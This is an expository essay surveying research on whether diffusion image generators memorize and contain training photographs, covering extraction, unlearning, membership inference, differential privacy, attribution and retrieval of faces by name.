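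This account helps explain Stable Diffusion's copies. As Merger and Goldt point out, a prompt reduces the number of training pictures that bear on the result. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, for example, has many neighbours among all the portraits in the training data, but perhaps very few among pictures captioned with her name, apart from copies of itself. Extra copies of a photograph don't behave like real neighbours, because blending a picture with itself gives the same picture.

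Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings, each built by rules that split symbols into smaller symbols, much as a scene divides into objects and objects into parts. Some rules were used more often than others. Although every string was unique, the models still memorized some of them, starting with those made of common parts. The researchers report the same tendency in models trained on images, and they warn that removing duplicates therefore gives no meaningful guarantee of privacy.

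They also measured copying of parts, which is harder than it sounds because a model that had memorized nothing would sometimes hit on a combination from the training data. Their measure corrects for this:

$$\lambda=\frac{P_{\text{model}}-P_{\text{fair}}}{1-P_{\text{fair}}}$$

If fair sampling would produce a combination from the training data 30 percent of the time and the model produces one 44 percent of the time, $\lambda$ is 0.2. The models began to overproduce common parts before they copied any whole string, so a developer who stops training early may avoid whole copies and still have a model that overproduces pieces of its training data.

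The two teams may disagree less than their titles suggest. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues ask which items a model memorizes first. The rules allow more than 6 billion strings, so almost all of the 20,000 in training have few close neighbours, and the experiment mainly varies how common their parts are. Merger and Goldt vary the neighbours, which is a separate property, since a picture made of common parts can still have no close neighbours.

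The practical advice for a private person whose photograph was used once is unclear. Merger and Goldt's results suggest that a plain passport-style portrait is safer than one with an unusual hat, which is consistent with the outliers Carlini and colleagues recovered from Imagen. But the results on strings are a reason not to rely on plainness. Neither team tested a large text-to-image model on ordinary portraits that appear only once.

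### From a caption to a copy

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, work out mathematically what happens when a user enters the caption of a memorized image. They follow the generator's two estimates, with and without the prompt, whose difference it exaggerates at each step. At the first step the input is pure static, so the estimate without the prompt is close to $\mu$, the average of all the training pictures. But if training has made the error for this caption and image small enough, the estimate with the prompt is already close to the memorized picture $x^*$. The combined estimate is then approximately

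$$\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

where $g$ is the strength of the exaggeration. With a common setting of 7.5, everything that distinguishes the photograph from the average picture enters the process at 7.5 times its natural strength. The next estimate without the prompt starts from this altered picture, so it can drift towards the photograph as well. If both estimates are close to the photograph at the last step, the model outputs a copy. The proof assumes that the network makes the best possible estimates, so it describes a mechanism and can't say how often a real model will copy.

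In Stable Diffusion 1.4, part of the trouble comes from how short captions are padded. The software that prepares captions always produces 77 units of text, and it fills the empty places in a short caption by repeating the end-of-text marker. The text encoder, CLIP, learned to store its summary of the whole caption in that marker, so the image generator receives the summary dozens of times.

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested the effect on 458 captions that reliably produce copies. They compared each new output with the original copy on a similarity scale where 1 is a match. The average similarity was still 0.42 when they blanked out the numbers for the caption's own words, but only 0.07 when they blanked out the padding instead. Padding with an exclamation mark reduced it to 0.14, with little effect on picture quality.

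Kim and No think this also explains why Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes so few exact copies, since it has a new text encoder and no longer pads captions with the end marker. Other researchers credit cleaner training data. Because both changed, separating their effects would require training two models that differ in only one of them. The new padding does not prevent all copying, since researchers have found captions that make version 2.0, which also uses it, copy training images. Like other safeguards during generation, changing the padding in a finished model does not change the weights.

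### Where the picture sits

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) tried to find which weights make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy training images. They took 500 captions known to trigger copying and searched the layers that feed the caption into the picture for neurons, the small units that make up a layer, with unusually high or low activity. They switched off these neurons until the copying stopped, then switched them back on one at a time to see which ones the copying depended on.

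Copies of whole images depended on a median of only four neurons, and for 28 captions on just one. Switching off randomly chosen neurons in the same layers made almost no difference. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, were involved in 17 percent of the captions that produced whole-image copies.

The photograph probably isn't stored in those neurons. A neuron in these layers has fewer than a thousand weights, or a couple of kilobytes, which is very little for a detailed photograph, and the podcast neuron was also involved in copying several different covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that such neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out. If so, removing the neurons stops the copying but leaves in place the weights that produce the image.

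In *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers and their co-authors showed that the model could still produce nearly all the images after the neurons for each one were switched off. Rather than trying new captions, they adjusted the numbers that the text encoder passes to the image generator, in 50 small steps that each brought the output closer to the missing photograph. With the neurons off, the original captions still produced 20 percent of the images, and the adjusted numbers produced 99 percent.

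The search uses the photograph as its target, so it is not extraction in the strict sense. It also raises the toothpick problem again, because the text input consists of tens of thousands of numbers, which is enough to hold a description of the photograph itself. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore ran the same search on training images that the model had not memorized. Fifty changes almost never produced a copy of these images, although more than 500 could. Memorized images often came back after far fewer than 50 changes, and this difference is the evidence that the weights supplied the picture.

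*Memorization Removal as a Two-Player Game* proposes, as a general standard, that researchers judge a defence by the work needed to defeat it. That seems right, because a model can be made to produce almost any picture with enough help, so the result of a yes-or-no test depends on how much help the test allows.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for a fixed location where an image is stored. They searched for text inputs that produce one image, starting from 100 random points, and each search found a different input. The network's internal activity differed between these inputs about as much as between captions for entirely different images. Two methods for finding the responsible weights also identified different weights. So a memorized photograph has no single location in the file, and a developer could not show a court or regulator the part that contains it. This isn't evidence that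 the photograph is absent, since the file as a whole still produces it.

### What removal removes

Retraining the model from scratch without an image is the only method that removes the image's contribution by construction. The new weights contain no copy of the image and are not even slightly influenced by it. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers look for ways to edit a finished one. A court that orders a company to destroy the weights avoids the technical problem, but the order also destroys everything else in them.

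Kowalczuk and colleagues applied their search to several cheaper methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | What it tries to change | Memorized images still recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off neurons (NeMo) | The route from the caption | 99% |
| Deleting selected weights (Wanda) | The route from the caption | 72% |
| Concept erasure (ESD) | What a word or phrase brings up | 98% |
| Concept erasure (Concept Ablation) | What a word or phrase brings up | 97% |
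| Unlearning one image at a time (SISS) | The image | 39% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights against the search | The image | 2% |

Deleting weights with Wanda, a pruning method, stopped all the original captions from producing copies, but it did not remove the images from the model. Deleting ten times as many weights removed them but badly damaged the model's ability to generate anything else.

Concept erasure retrains a model so that a word such as "car" no longer produces cars, which is a different goal from removing a particular photograph. A developer could use it to stop a celebrity's name from producing their face. But a memorized photograph of the celebrity may still be in the weights, and someone with the model file could retrieve it without using the name. Concept erasure is also too broad for removing one photograph, because the owner of a photograph of a car does not usually want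 the model to stop producing cars.

Approximate unlearning tries to adjust a finished model until it behaves as if the image had never been in the training data. One such method, SISS, makes 35 small adjustments for each image and removed most of the images. Kowalczuk and colleagues developed the most successful method in the table. They searched for many text inputs that produced each memorized photograph, then retrained all the weights so that those inputs produced similar but different pictures. This did not reduce image quality. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the same procedure left 6 percent of the images recoverable.

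The results are impressive, but the researchers used the same kind of search to train the model and to test it, and a different attack might do better. The developer also has to know which images the model has memorized. The method doesn't remove a photograph's influence, because it starts from weights that the photograph helped to set, and the replacement pictures keep its content and style. If the photograph is a portrait, the new model might still draw someone very like the person in it.

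Fine-tuned models present a further difficulty, because people share them without the pictures they used. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, try to clean such a model using only its weights. Many people distribute fine-tuning as a LoRA, a small file of changes to add to a public model. Yu and colleagues split these changes into separate directions and calculate how well each one lines up with the main directions already present in the public model:

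$$a_i=\cos^2\theta_i^{L}\,\cos^2\theta_i^{R}$$

The two angles measure how far the change departs from the model's main directions on the input and output sides. A score near 1 means the change mostly reuses what the model already had. If 100 of 1,000 directions on each side count as main, a random change would score 0.01 on average. Changes that score no higher than random are suspect, so the filter weakens or deletes them.

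To test the idea, the researchers trained a LoRA on data that included 50 marked images, each repeated 50 times. Copying fell to the level of the public model when they kept only the well-aligned changes, but persisted when they kept only the others. This suggests that memorized detail can be partly separable in a small set of changes, even if it has no fixed location in a full model. In a broader comparison on celebrity portraits, the gentler version of the filter reduced average similarity to the training images from 0.93 to 0.52 on one public model and from 0.84 to 0.68 on another. Researchers often treat scores above 0.5 or 0.7 as copies, so many individual portraits could still count as copies after filtering. The filter would help someone whose colleague has posted a model of her, but it would not justify telling her that her pictures are gone.

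Even retraining removes only the influence of the pictures the developer knows to leave out. For a private person with one much-copied photograph, the developer would have to find every copy, including the T-shirt variants that duplicate-detection tools often miss. A celebrity who has one picture removed still has thousands of others in the training data. If a private person's photograph was used once and nobody can extract it, retraining would remove its small influence, but she would probably see no difference in the model's output. Someone with no photograph in the data has nothing to remove, and a user could still upload her picture to the retrained model.

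## Influence on the weights without a recoverable image

A photograph that nobody can extract may still have helped to shape the model. To measure how much, a developer would have to train the model several times with the photograph and several times without it, then compare the average behavior of the two groups. Comparing the weights number by number would not help, because training uses random noise and a random order of pictures, so even two runs on identical data produce different weights.

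### Training with and without a picture

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made this comparison for classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to pictures. They used a measure that Feldman had proposed in earlier work:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without the picture $x_i$, whose label is $y_i$. The first term is how often a model $h$ labels the picture correctly when trained with it, and the second is how often it does so when trained without it. If the terms are 95 and 15 percent, the score is 0.8. Researchers often call this counterfactual memorization. It differs from storing a recoverable copy, since a classifier outputs only labels and can't redraw a picture however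 high the score.

Rare pictures tend to score higher than common ones. Removing one of ten thousand pictures of tabby cats from a training set makes almost no difference, but a model trained without the set's only picture of a hairless cat may never label a hairless cat correctly. Feldman theorizes that large datasets contain many such one-off examples, so a network can get close to the best possible accuracy only by memorizing individual pictures. Training cannot distinguish the useful rare pictures from mislabelled ones, so the network memorizes both.

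Testing this by removing one picture at a time would take millions of training runs, even for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. About 1,400 networks therefore trained on any given picture, and 600 did not. About 32 percent of the pictures scored 0.3 or more, and those that did were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled pictures. They also found 1,298 test pictures that depended noticeably on one training picture, which usually looked much like the test picture.

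An image generator has no label to get right, but its error in estimating static can take the place of the label. The influence of a group of training pictures $G$ on the model's handling of some picture $z$ is then

$$I(G,z)=\mathbb{E}[L(z)\mid \text{training without } G]-\mathbb{E}[L(z)\mid \text{training with } G]$$

where $L(z)$ is the error on $z$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training runs.

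The choice of $G$ greatly affects the measured influence for two of the four people. If a private person's photograph appears a hundred times in the training data, removing one copy leaves 99 others, so the measured influence is close to zero. Removing all hundred could make a large difference. Similarly, removing any one of a celebrity's thousands of photographs may have little effect, even though the model learned her face from them collectively. A developer who finds that no single picture had much influence therefore can't conclude that the person's pictures had little influence as a group.

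### Guessing whether a photograph was in the training data

Someone outside the company can't retrain the model, but may be able to detect influence from the finished weights. In the usual form of membership inference, the tester adds a chosen amount of static to the photograph and has the model estimate the static. Training lowers the error on pictures in the training data, so the tester guesses that the photograph was among them if the error falls below some threshold. *Model Will Tell* (2024) describes a version for portraits that is easier to explain to a layperson. The tester damages the face in the picture, has the model restore it, and compares the restored face with the original.

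But some pictures are easy for any model. A photograph of a blank wall may have a lower error than a crowded street scene even if only the street scene was in the training data. In *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, Joseph and Hoshen (2026) found that in a small diffusion model the errors for pictures inside and outside the training data overlapped by 45 percent, even at the noise level that separated them best.

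For fine-tuned models they correct for difficulty by using the original model as a reference:

$$r(x)=\log L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\log L_{\text{original}}(x)$$

If a picture of a wall has an error of 0.10 in both the original and the fine-tuned model, its score is 0. If fine-tuning lowers the error on a portrait from 0.30 to 0.27, its score is about −0.11. This suggests that the portrait may have been in the fine-tuning data, even though its error is still higher than the wall's. When the original model isn't available, researchers compare the error at one noise level with the errors at a lower and a higher level, because a picture that is difficult at one level tends to be difficult at others, while training on it mainly affects the error at some levels.

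The score for such a test should reflect the harm of a false accusation. Researchers therefore set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags, say, 1 percent of pictures from outside the training data, then measure what share of the training pictures it catches. Random guessing would catch 1 percent. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training picture as more likely to be from the training data than a randomly chosen outside picture. Random guessing gives 0.5.

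*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reported tests on small models, some of them trained on faces. The tests identified every training picture and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 pictures from outside the training set. They became less accurate as the training sets grew.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, identified two reasons why published results were too optimistic. Many studies used models trained on a small set of pictures for hundreds of passes, whereas a large generator may make only one or two passes through its training data. Others took the pictures that weren't used in training from a different collection, so a test could succeed by recognizing the collection. Liang and You demonstrated this by training a network to sort the two groups without using the diffusion model. On one popular pairing,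 the network correctly identified 90 percent of the training pictures and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the others. When both groups came from the same collection, it did little better than guessing.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, have since done somewhat better on matched pictures, using only the model's outputs. They reword a picture's caption in many ways and check how closely the outputs still resemble the picture. If the model has fitted that caption tightly to that picture, small changes in wording should reduce the resemblance less.

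| Test | Training pictures caught | Outside pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, compared with the original (Joseph and Hoshen) | 97–99.8% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, outside pictures from another collection (Liang and You) | 21–31% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, matched outside pictures (Liang and You) | 1.3–1.6% | 1% |
| Four versions of Stable Diffusion, reworded captions (Qi and colleagues) | 14–18% | 5% |

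The second and third rows describe the same three methods on the same model. Almost all of the methods' apparent success came from the choice of outside pictures.

Suppose a private person wants to know whether her photograph was in the training data, and she uses a test from the last row that catches 16 percent of training pictures and wrongly flags 5 percent of others. If the probability was 50 percent before the test, a positive result raises it to 76 percent. If it was 1 percent, a positive result raises it to about 3 percent. A negative result barely changes either probability, because the test misses 84 percent of training pictures.

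Qi and colleagues also report success on closed models such as DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. They treated pictures from LAION as training pictures and Flickr photographs posted since January 2025 as outside pictures. They filtered the two groups to make them alike, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the LAION pictures were in the training data.

### From one photograph to a person

A tester can strengthen a weak signal by averaging it over many pictures. Averaging 30 independent scores makes the gap between the two groups about 5.5 times larger relative to the noise. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the AUC rose from about 0.66 for a single picture to more than 0.95 for sets of 30.

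In dataset inference, as *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) explains, the tester compares the average score of the suspect set with that of a set the developer did not use, and checks whether chance could explain the difference. The number of pictures needed varies a lot. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) presents an improved method that reduces it from 300–500 to under 150 in several cases.

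A celebrity or a photo agency has that many pictures, but a private person with one photograph doesn't. A hundred copies of that photograph wouldn't help, because they would all get nearly the same score. The comparison set is also hard to find. Photographs taken after the model's release can't have been in its training data, but they show the person at an older age and were often taken with a newer camera.

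*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) shows that an early form of the method, designed to spot stolen models, can wrongly flag a model as stolen when its developer trained on different data of the same kind. This is a problem for an agency trying to prove that a model was trained on its own pictures of a star, because a rival's pictures of her may have had the same effect on the model. It matters less to the star if she only wants to know whether any photograph of her was in the data.

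Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, tested whether they could tell from a model if a person's photographs were in its training data. They trained small diffusion models on two collections of faces: Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, and CelebA, with about 200,000 pictures of 10,177 people. To test a person, they took several photographs of her, which did not have to be the ones in the training data. They covered parts of the face, added static, and measured how accurately and consistently the model reconstructed each photograph. With eight photographs per person, the best accuracy was 92 percent on LFW and 78 percent on CelebA.

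These figures may be unreliable because the paper gives conflicting accounts of its data split. It says in one place that the same person could have pictures in both the training set and the comparison set held back from training, and in another that no person appeared in both. If the first account is right, some of the supposed outsiders would have been in the training data. Only 1,680 people in LFW have two or more pictures, so a test that uses eight pictures per person can cover only a small part of the collection. The method also needs full access to the weights, and the models are tiny by current standards.

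Man, Wei and Chen (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, tested faces on larger image generators. They fine-tuned each model on about six pictures of a person, once to learn the person and once to unlearn them, and measured how much the outputs changed. The AUC was 0.90 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.70 for its larger successor, SDXL. The people they counted as absent from the training data came from recent social media uploads, the kind of mismatch Liang and You warn about. They also checked their labels partly by testing whether the model could draw the person on request, which probably favoured famous faces.

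Another approach relies on names. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues tested CLIP, Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, with photographs of a person and reported very high accuracy at telling whether that person was in its training data. The test assumes that CLIP has learned to link names with faces, as *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) explains, so it could miss someone in the data whose photographs never appeared beside her name.

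The most careful recent measurements come from *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, for which Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face recognition systems and tested whether a system grouped pictures of the same person more tightly if that person was in its training data. After the longest training, the best single measure had an AUC of at least 0.99 for systems trained on 1,000 people, but only 0.64 to 0.73 for those trained on 100,000. The comparison group again mattered, since adding profile views to the pictures of people outside the training data could raise the AUC by 0.26, while training itself accounted for only 0.21 above chance. Image generators are a different kind of model, but the drop in AUC with more people is a reason not to expect the LFW result to hold for a generator trained on millions of faces.

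### Limiting influence in advance

Instead of looking for influence afterwards, a developer can limit it during training. Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure $M$. For any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one item, and any set $S$ of possible resulting models, it requires that

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

$\varepsilon$ limits how much difference one item may make, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the item can make no difference.

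Suppose someone believes there is an even chance that the photograph of the woman in the red coat was in the training data, and then studies the finished model by any method whatever. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, nothing they find can be more than $e\approx2.72$ times as probable with her photograph as without it. Their odds can rise from 1 to 1 to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 73 percent. In general, a prior belief $p$ can rise to at most

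$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{p\,e^{\varepsilon}+1-p}$$

With $\varepsilon=8$ the factor is about 2,981, so an even chance can rise to 99.97 percent. That is barely a limit, although a particular attack may fall far short of it.

The guarantee also limits membership tests. At $\varepsilon=1$, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of pictures from outside the training set can correctly flag at most 2.7 percent of training pictures. The older tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 flagged a smaller share than that, but their results don't guarantee that a better test would also fail.

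The protection weakens for people with several pictures. If the guarantee covers one picture at a time, removing eight pictures takes eight steps, and each step can multiply the probabilities by $e^{\varepsilon}$. Eight pictures at $\varepsilon=1$ therefore get the same guarantee as one picture at $\varepsilon=8$, which raises the upper limit on a belief that started at 50 percent from 73 to 99.97 percent. The guarantee is worthless for a celebrity with thousands of photographs. It is also worthless for a private person whose one photograph appears a hundred times, unless the developer finds and removes the copies first. It works best for a private person whose photograph appears once, who was probably already the least exposed.

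A developer can fix this by defining the guarantee per person, so that $D$ and $D'$ differ by all the pictures of one person. But that requires working out which pictures show the same person, including strangers in the background. For a collection scraped from the web, that would probably mean running face recognition on everyone in it.

Training with differential privacy usually means capping each picture's contribution to a weight update and adding random noise to the total. The noise hides individual contributions but also interferes with learning. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* found that training this way weakened its attacks but severely reduced the models' usefulness.

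### Tracing an output back to training pictures

Membership inference tests whether a given photograph was in the training data, while data attribution looks for the training pictures that a generated picture derives from. Saying that an output derives from certain photographs usually means that the model would have produced something different if it had been trained without them.

The most direct check is to remove those photographs, retrain, and generate the picture again from the same starting static. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for 60 generated pictures, each time removing the 1,000 training pictures that a given method ranks as most influential. On CelebA, removing the pictures ranked highest by the paper's new method changed the output by a median distance of 14.4, compared with 13.2 for an established method and 10.3 for removing the pictures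 that looked most like the output. Resemblance is therefore an imperfect guide to influence, and a generated face may look like a particular woman even though other people's photographs did more to produce it.

Retraining a large generator for every output takes too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) ranks pictures with a quick comparison of text and image features and uses retraining only to check the ranking. Matching captions alone did better than chance but was not enough.

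*GUDA* (2026) estimates the influence of a whole group, such as all the pictures in one artistic style, by making the model unlearn the group. Its estimates agreed with results from models trained without the group when the groups were clearly distinct. In the Stable Diffusion test, the comparison models all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning, so the test provides little evidence about pictures in the original training data. The agreement also may not extend to ordinary portraits of different people, which are much less distinct than artistic styles.

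Another option is to design the system so that no estimate is needed. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) combines diffusion models so that leaving out one source gives exactly the system that would have existed without it. This could suit a company that licenses pictures from a few dozen agencies and wants to pay them according to use. The method can't be applied afterwards to a single model trained on everyone's pictures together.

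All these checks remove many pictures at once, because removing one rarely changes an output visibly. If a private person has only one ordinary photograph in the training data, an output will usually depend on it about as much as on a vast number of others.

### Whether changing the weights is enough

A photograph's lasting effect on the weights is not enough to show that they contain it. Almost every training picture changed the weights, and the change is still there. The same is true of the random static that the program mixed with the photograph and the order in which the pictures came up, and nobody would say the weights contain those.

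Influence can also pass from one model to another. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) studied 11 face recognition systems trained on synthetic faces from generators that had trained on real ones. The study included seven collections of real faces. From a system's behaviour, the researchers could identify the collection behind its generator for 6 of the 11 systems. The real photographs had left a trace in systems that never trained on them. If any influence counted as containment, the people in those photographs would be in the recognition systems too, and in anything later trained on those systems' outputs. But the researchers identified collections, which is no evidence that anyone could find a particular person.

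Classifying the four people by whether they influenced the weights at all is also not very useful. It separates only the person with no photograph from the other three, and current tests can rarely distinguish her from the private person whose photograph appears once in a large generator's training data.

A defender of the argument can reply that influence comes in degrees, and that enough of it counts as containment. This is a good reply, because a counterfactual memorization score of 0.8 is a real fact about a picture, and a score near zero is a reason to drop the claim that the weights contain the person in it. But the score depends on which pictures the researcher removes and which behaviour they then measure. Depending on those choices, two people can get different scores even though a simple "yes, the weights contain them" would apply equally to both.

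If a developer removed every photograph of the celebrity and retrained the model, its error on a photograph of her that it had never trained on would probably rise. That would mean the original weights held information about her face. If the developer instead removed the only photograph of a private person, the error on that photograph might rise a little, while the error on other photographs of her might not change. In that case, the original weights held a trace of the photograph but no measurable information about the person. For the private person with the much-copied photograph, removing all the copies should sharply raise the error on that photograph, but whether the error would also rise on other pictures of her is an open question. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a large image generator, where each comparison would require retraining the model.

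## Faces that a model can produce from a name or description

Whether a face is recognizable depends on who is looking, so a test of identity retrieval needs a stricter definition. A model retrieves a person's identity if, given a name or description but no photograph, it produces faces that a face recognition system matches to that person more often than chance and more often than it matches faces produced from comparable names.

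The comparison with other names is needed because a model can infer a good deal about a person from their name alone. Alper and colleagues blended the faces a model generated for unfamiliar names such as Gertrude Schwartz and Mehmet Demir, and each blend showed a typical gender, age and ethnicity for the name. A real Mehmet Demir would probably look more like the model's guess than like a random face, even if the model had never trained on a picture of him.

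A test for retrieval compares only faces, rather than whole pictures as a test for copying does. The new picture of Barack Obama therefore counts as retrieval, but a near-exact copy of a photograph taken from behind would not, because it shows no face.

### Scoring a likeness, and matches by accident

Most of these studies use ArcFace, a network that turns a face into 512 numbers. Researchers scale the numbers so that multiplying two faces' lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives 1 for identical lists and about 0 for most pairs of strangers. If $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are the lists for $k$ generated faces and $g$ is the list for a real photograph, the average likeness is

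$$s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\cdot g$$

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or no. The false match rate is how often two different people count as a match at that cut-off.

Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000. If a researcher compares one generated face with one unrelated person, an accidental match is very unlikely. If the researcher compares the same face with a million people, about ten will match by accident:

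$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=10$$

The chance of no match is about 1 in 22,000. If the picture does show someone in the database, the search will return that person along with about ten strangers. So a woman who comes across a generated face that matches hers has only weak evidence that the model learned it from her, because somebody was almost bound to match. The evidence is much stronger if a researcher chose her name before generating the face.

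Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a researcher makes 1,000 pictures for a name and counts the person as retrieved when any of them matches, the chance of a false match rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, assuming the pictures are independent.

The false match rate also varies between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports tests on synthetic people with the cut-off set for an overall false match rate of 0.1 percent. On video frames, one system falsely matched Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces 2 to 2.5 times as often as the average. If that ratio held in the example above, searching for a face from one of these groups among a million people from the same group would produce 20 to 25 accidental matches.

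A sound test therefore needs several controls, such as asking the model for the faces of people who were not in its training data. Any likeness to them must come from chance or from what their names suggest. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) uses a comparable control for police searches. It compares each face with 167 candidates, and in some runs the right person is not among them, so any match is then an error.

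Lookalikes are another useful control. If the output matches a sister or a professional impersonator as well as it matches the named person, the model may have learned only a type of face. Whoever runs the test should also check who else has the name. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not, and give the example of Michael Jordan, the name of both the basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. If a model drew the player when someone wanted the researcher, the test would count this as a failure even though the model had produced the face of a real person with that name.

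### Who comes up by name

The NAMESAKES study by Alper and colleagues is the broadest test of retrieval by name. They started from about 190,000 English Wikipedia entries on people, grouped them by page views, and sampled evenly across the groups so that obscure people would not greatly outnumber very famous ones. They kept only entries that had a freely licensed photograph with a detectable face, which left 1,269 people. They made the invented names, such as "Jolie Fuster", by changing the spelling of each real name as little as possible.

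The tests used two versions of SDXL and two of Flux, another image generator, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model made four pictures from the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by a name, and ArcFace compared the pictures with that person's Wikipedia photograph.

The researchers treated likeness as a matter of degree and set no cut-off, so they gave no percentage of people whose faces the models could retrieve. The degree of likeness depended on the model. For the actress Casey Wilson, both versions of SDXL scored above 0.37, while both versions of Flux scored below 0.07, about the score expected for a stranger. Flux's users have speculated that its developers rewrote captions or removed people's names from the training data.

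The moderate correlations with page views imply that fame accounts for only 13 to 28 percent of the variation in likeness, depending on the model. A better predictor was how much the four pictures for a name resembled one another, which the researchers measured as

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the four lists of numbers. Four identical faces give 0, and four unrelated ones give 0.75. The researchers combined this with a measure of how close the typical face for one name was to the typical face for any other, because unfamiliar names tend to produce similar default faces. Together the two measures explained 58 percent of the variation in likeness for the basic version of SDXL and 33 to 44 percent for the other models.

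This method needs no photograph, so people could check their own names without uploading their faces. But consistency can mislead, because a model can draw fairly consistent faces for an invented name. In a check on the basic version of SDXL, the invented names had an average $\delta$ of 0.58, which works out to an average similarity of about 0.23 between pictures for the same name.

Alper and colleagues also used the two measures to tell real names from invented ones. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

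| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth of the set, the AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.56, so the models responded to these people's names much as they did to invented ones. The researchers matched the invented names to the real ones in spelling but not in the gender or ethnicity they suggest, which may account for some of the difference between "Shakira" and "Shakiba".

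The ArcFace scores are also less reliable for some groups than for others. When volunteers rated the likeness of pictures of 100 people, their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.74 for White people, but only 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. The correlation was also lower for women than for men. A low score for a Black or Asian person is therefore weaker evidence that a model cannot draw them. About three quarters of the people in the set are White, so the results for other groups are also based on fewer names.

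Studies that use only celebrities report stronger results. *ForceForget* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made highly recognizable portraits of 110 named celebrities. A celebrity detector scored the portraits, which is reasonable for film stars but would not work for a private person.

### How many photographs it takes

For models trained on LAION, researchers can count the photographs of each person instead of relying on page views. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) did this for 400 celebrities and 400 politicians to find what they call the imitation threshold, the number of training pictures at which a model starts to produce a recognizable likeness.

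They searched the captions for each name and used face recognition to discard pictures that did not show the person. For example, some captions that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, accompany pictures she isn't in. They then had each model make 1,000 pictures per person and measured their average similarity to the ten closest training pictures. They sorted the people by number of training pictures and used a standard statistical method to find the first point where the average similarity score jumped.

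| Model | Captioned pictures in training collection | Threshold for celebrities | Threshold for politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 |

In the first version of the paper, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), the thresholds for faces on the three Stable Diffusion models ranged from 234 to 527 images. The thresholds in the later version were of the same order of magnitude, but the exact numbers depend on the method.

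The set included more than two dozen celebrities with no training pictures, who served as a control group. People with few or no training pictures scored close to 0. In a separate check, 15 volunteers rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom were below the threshold. For 82.5 percent of the celebrities, the threshold correctly predicted whether the volunteers would see a likeness.

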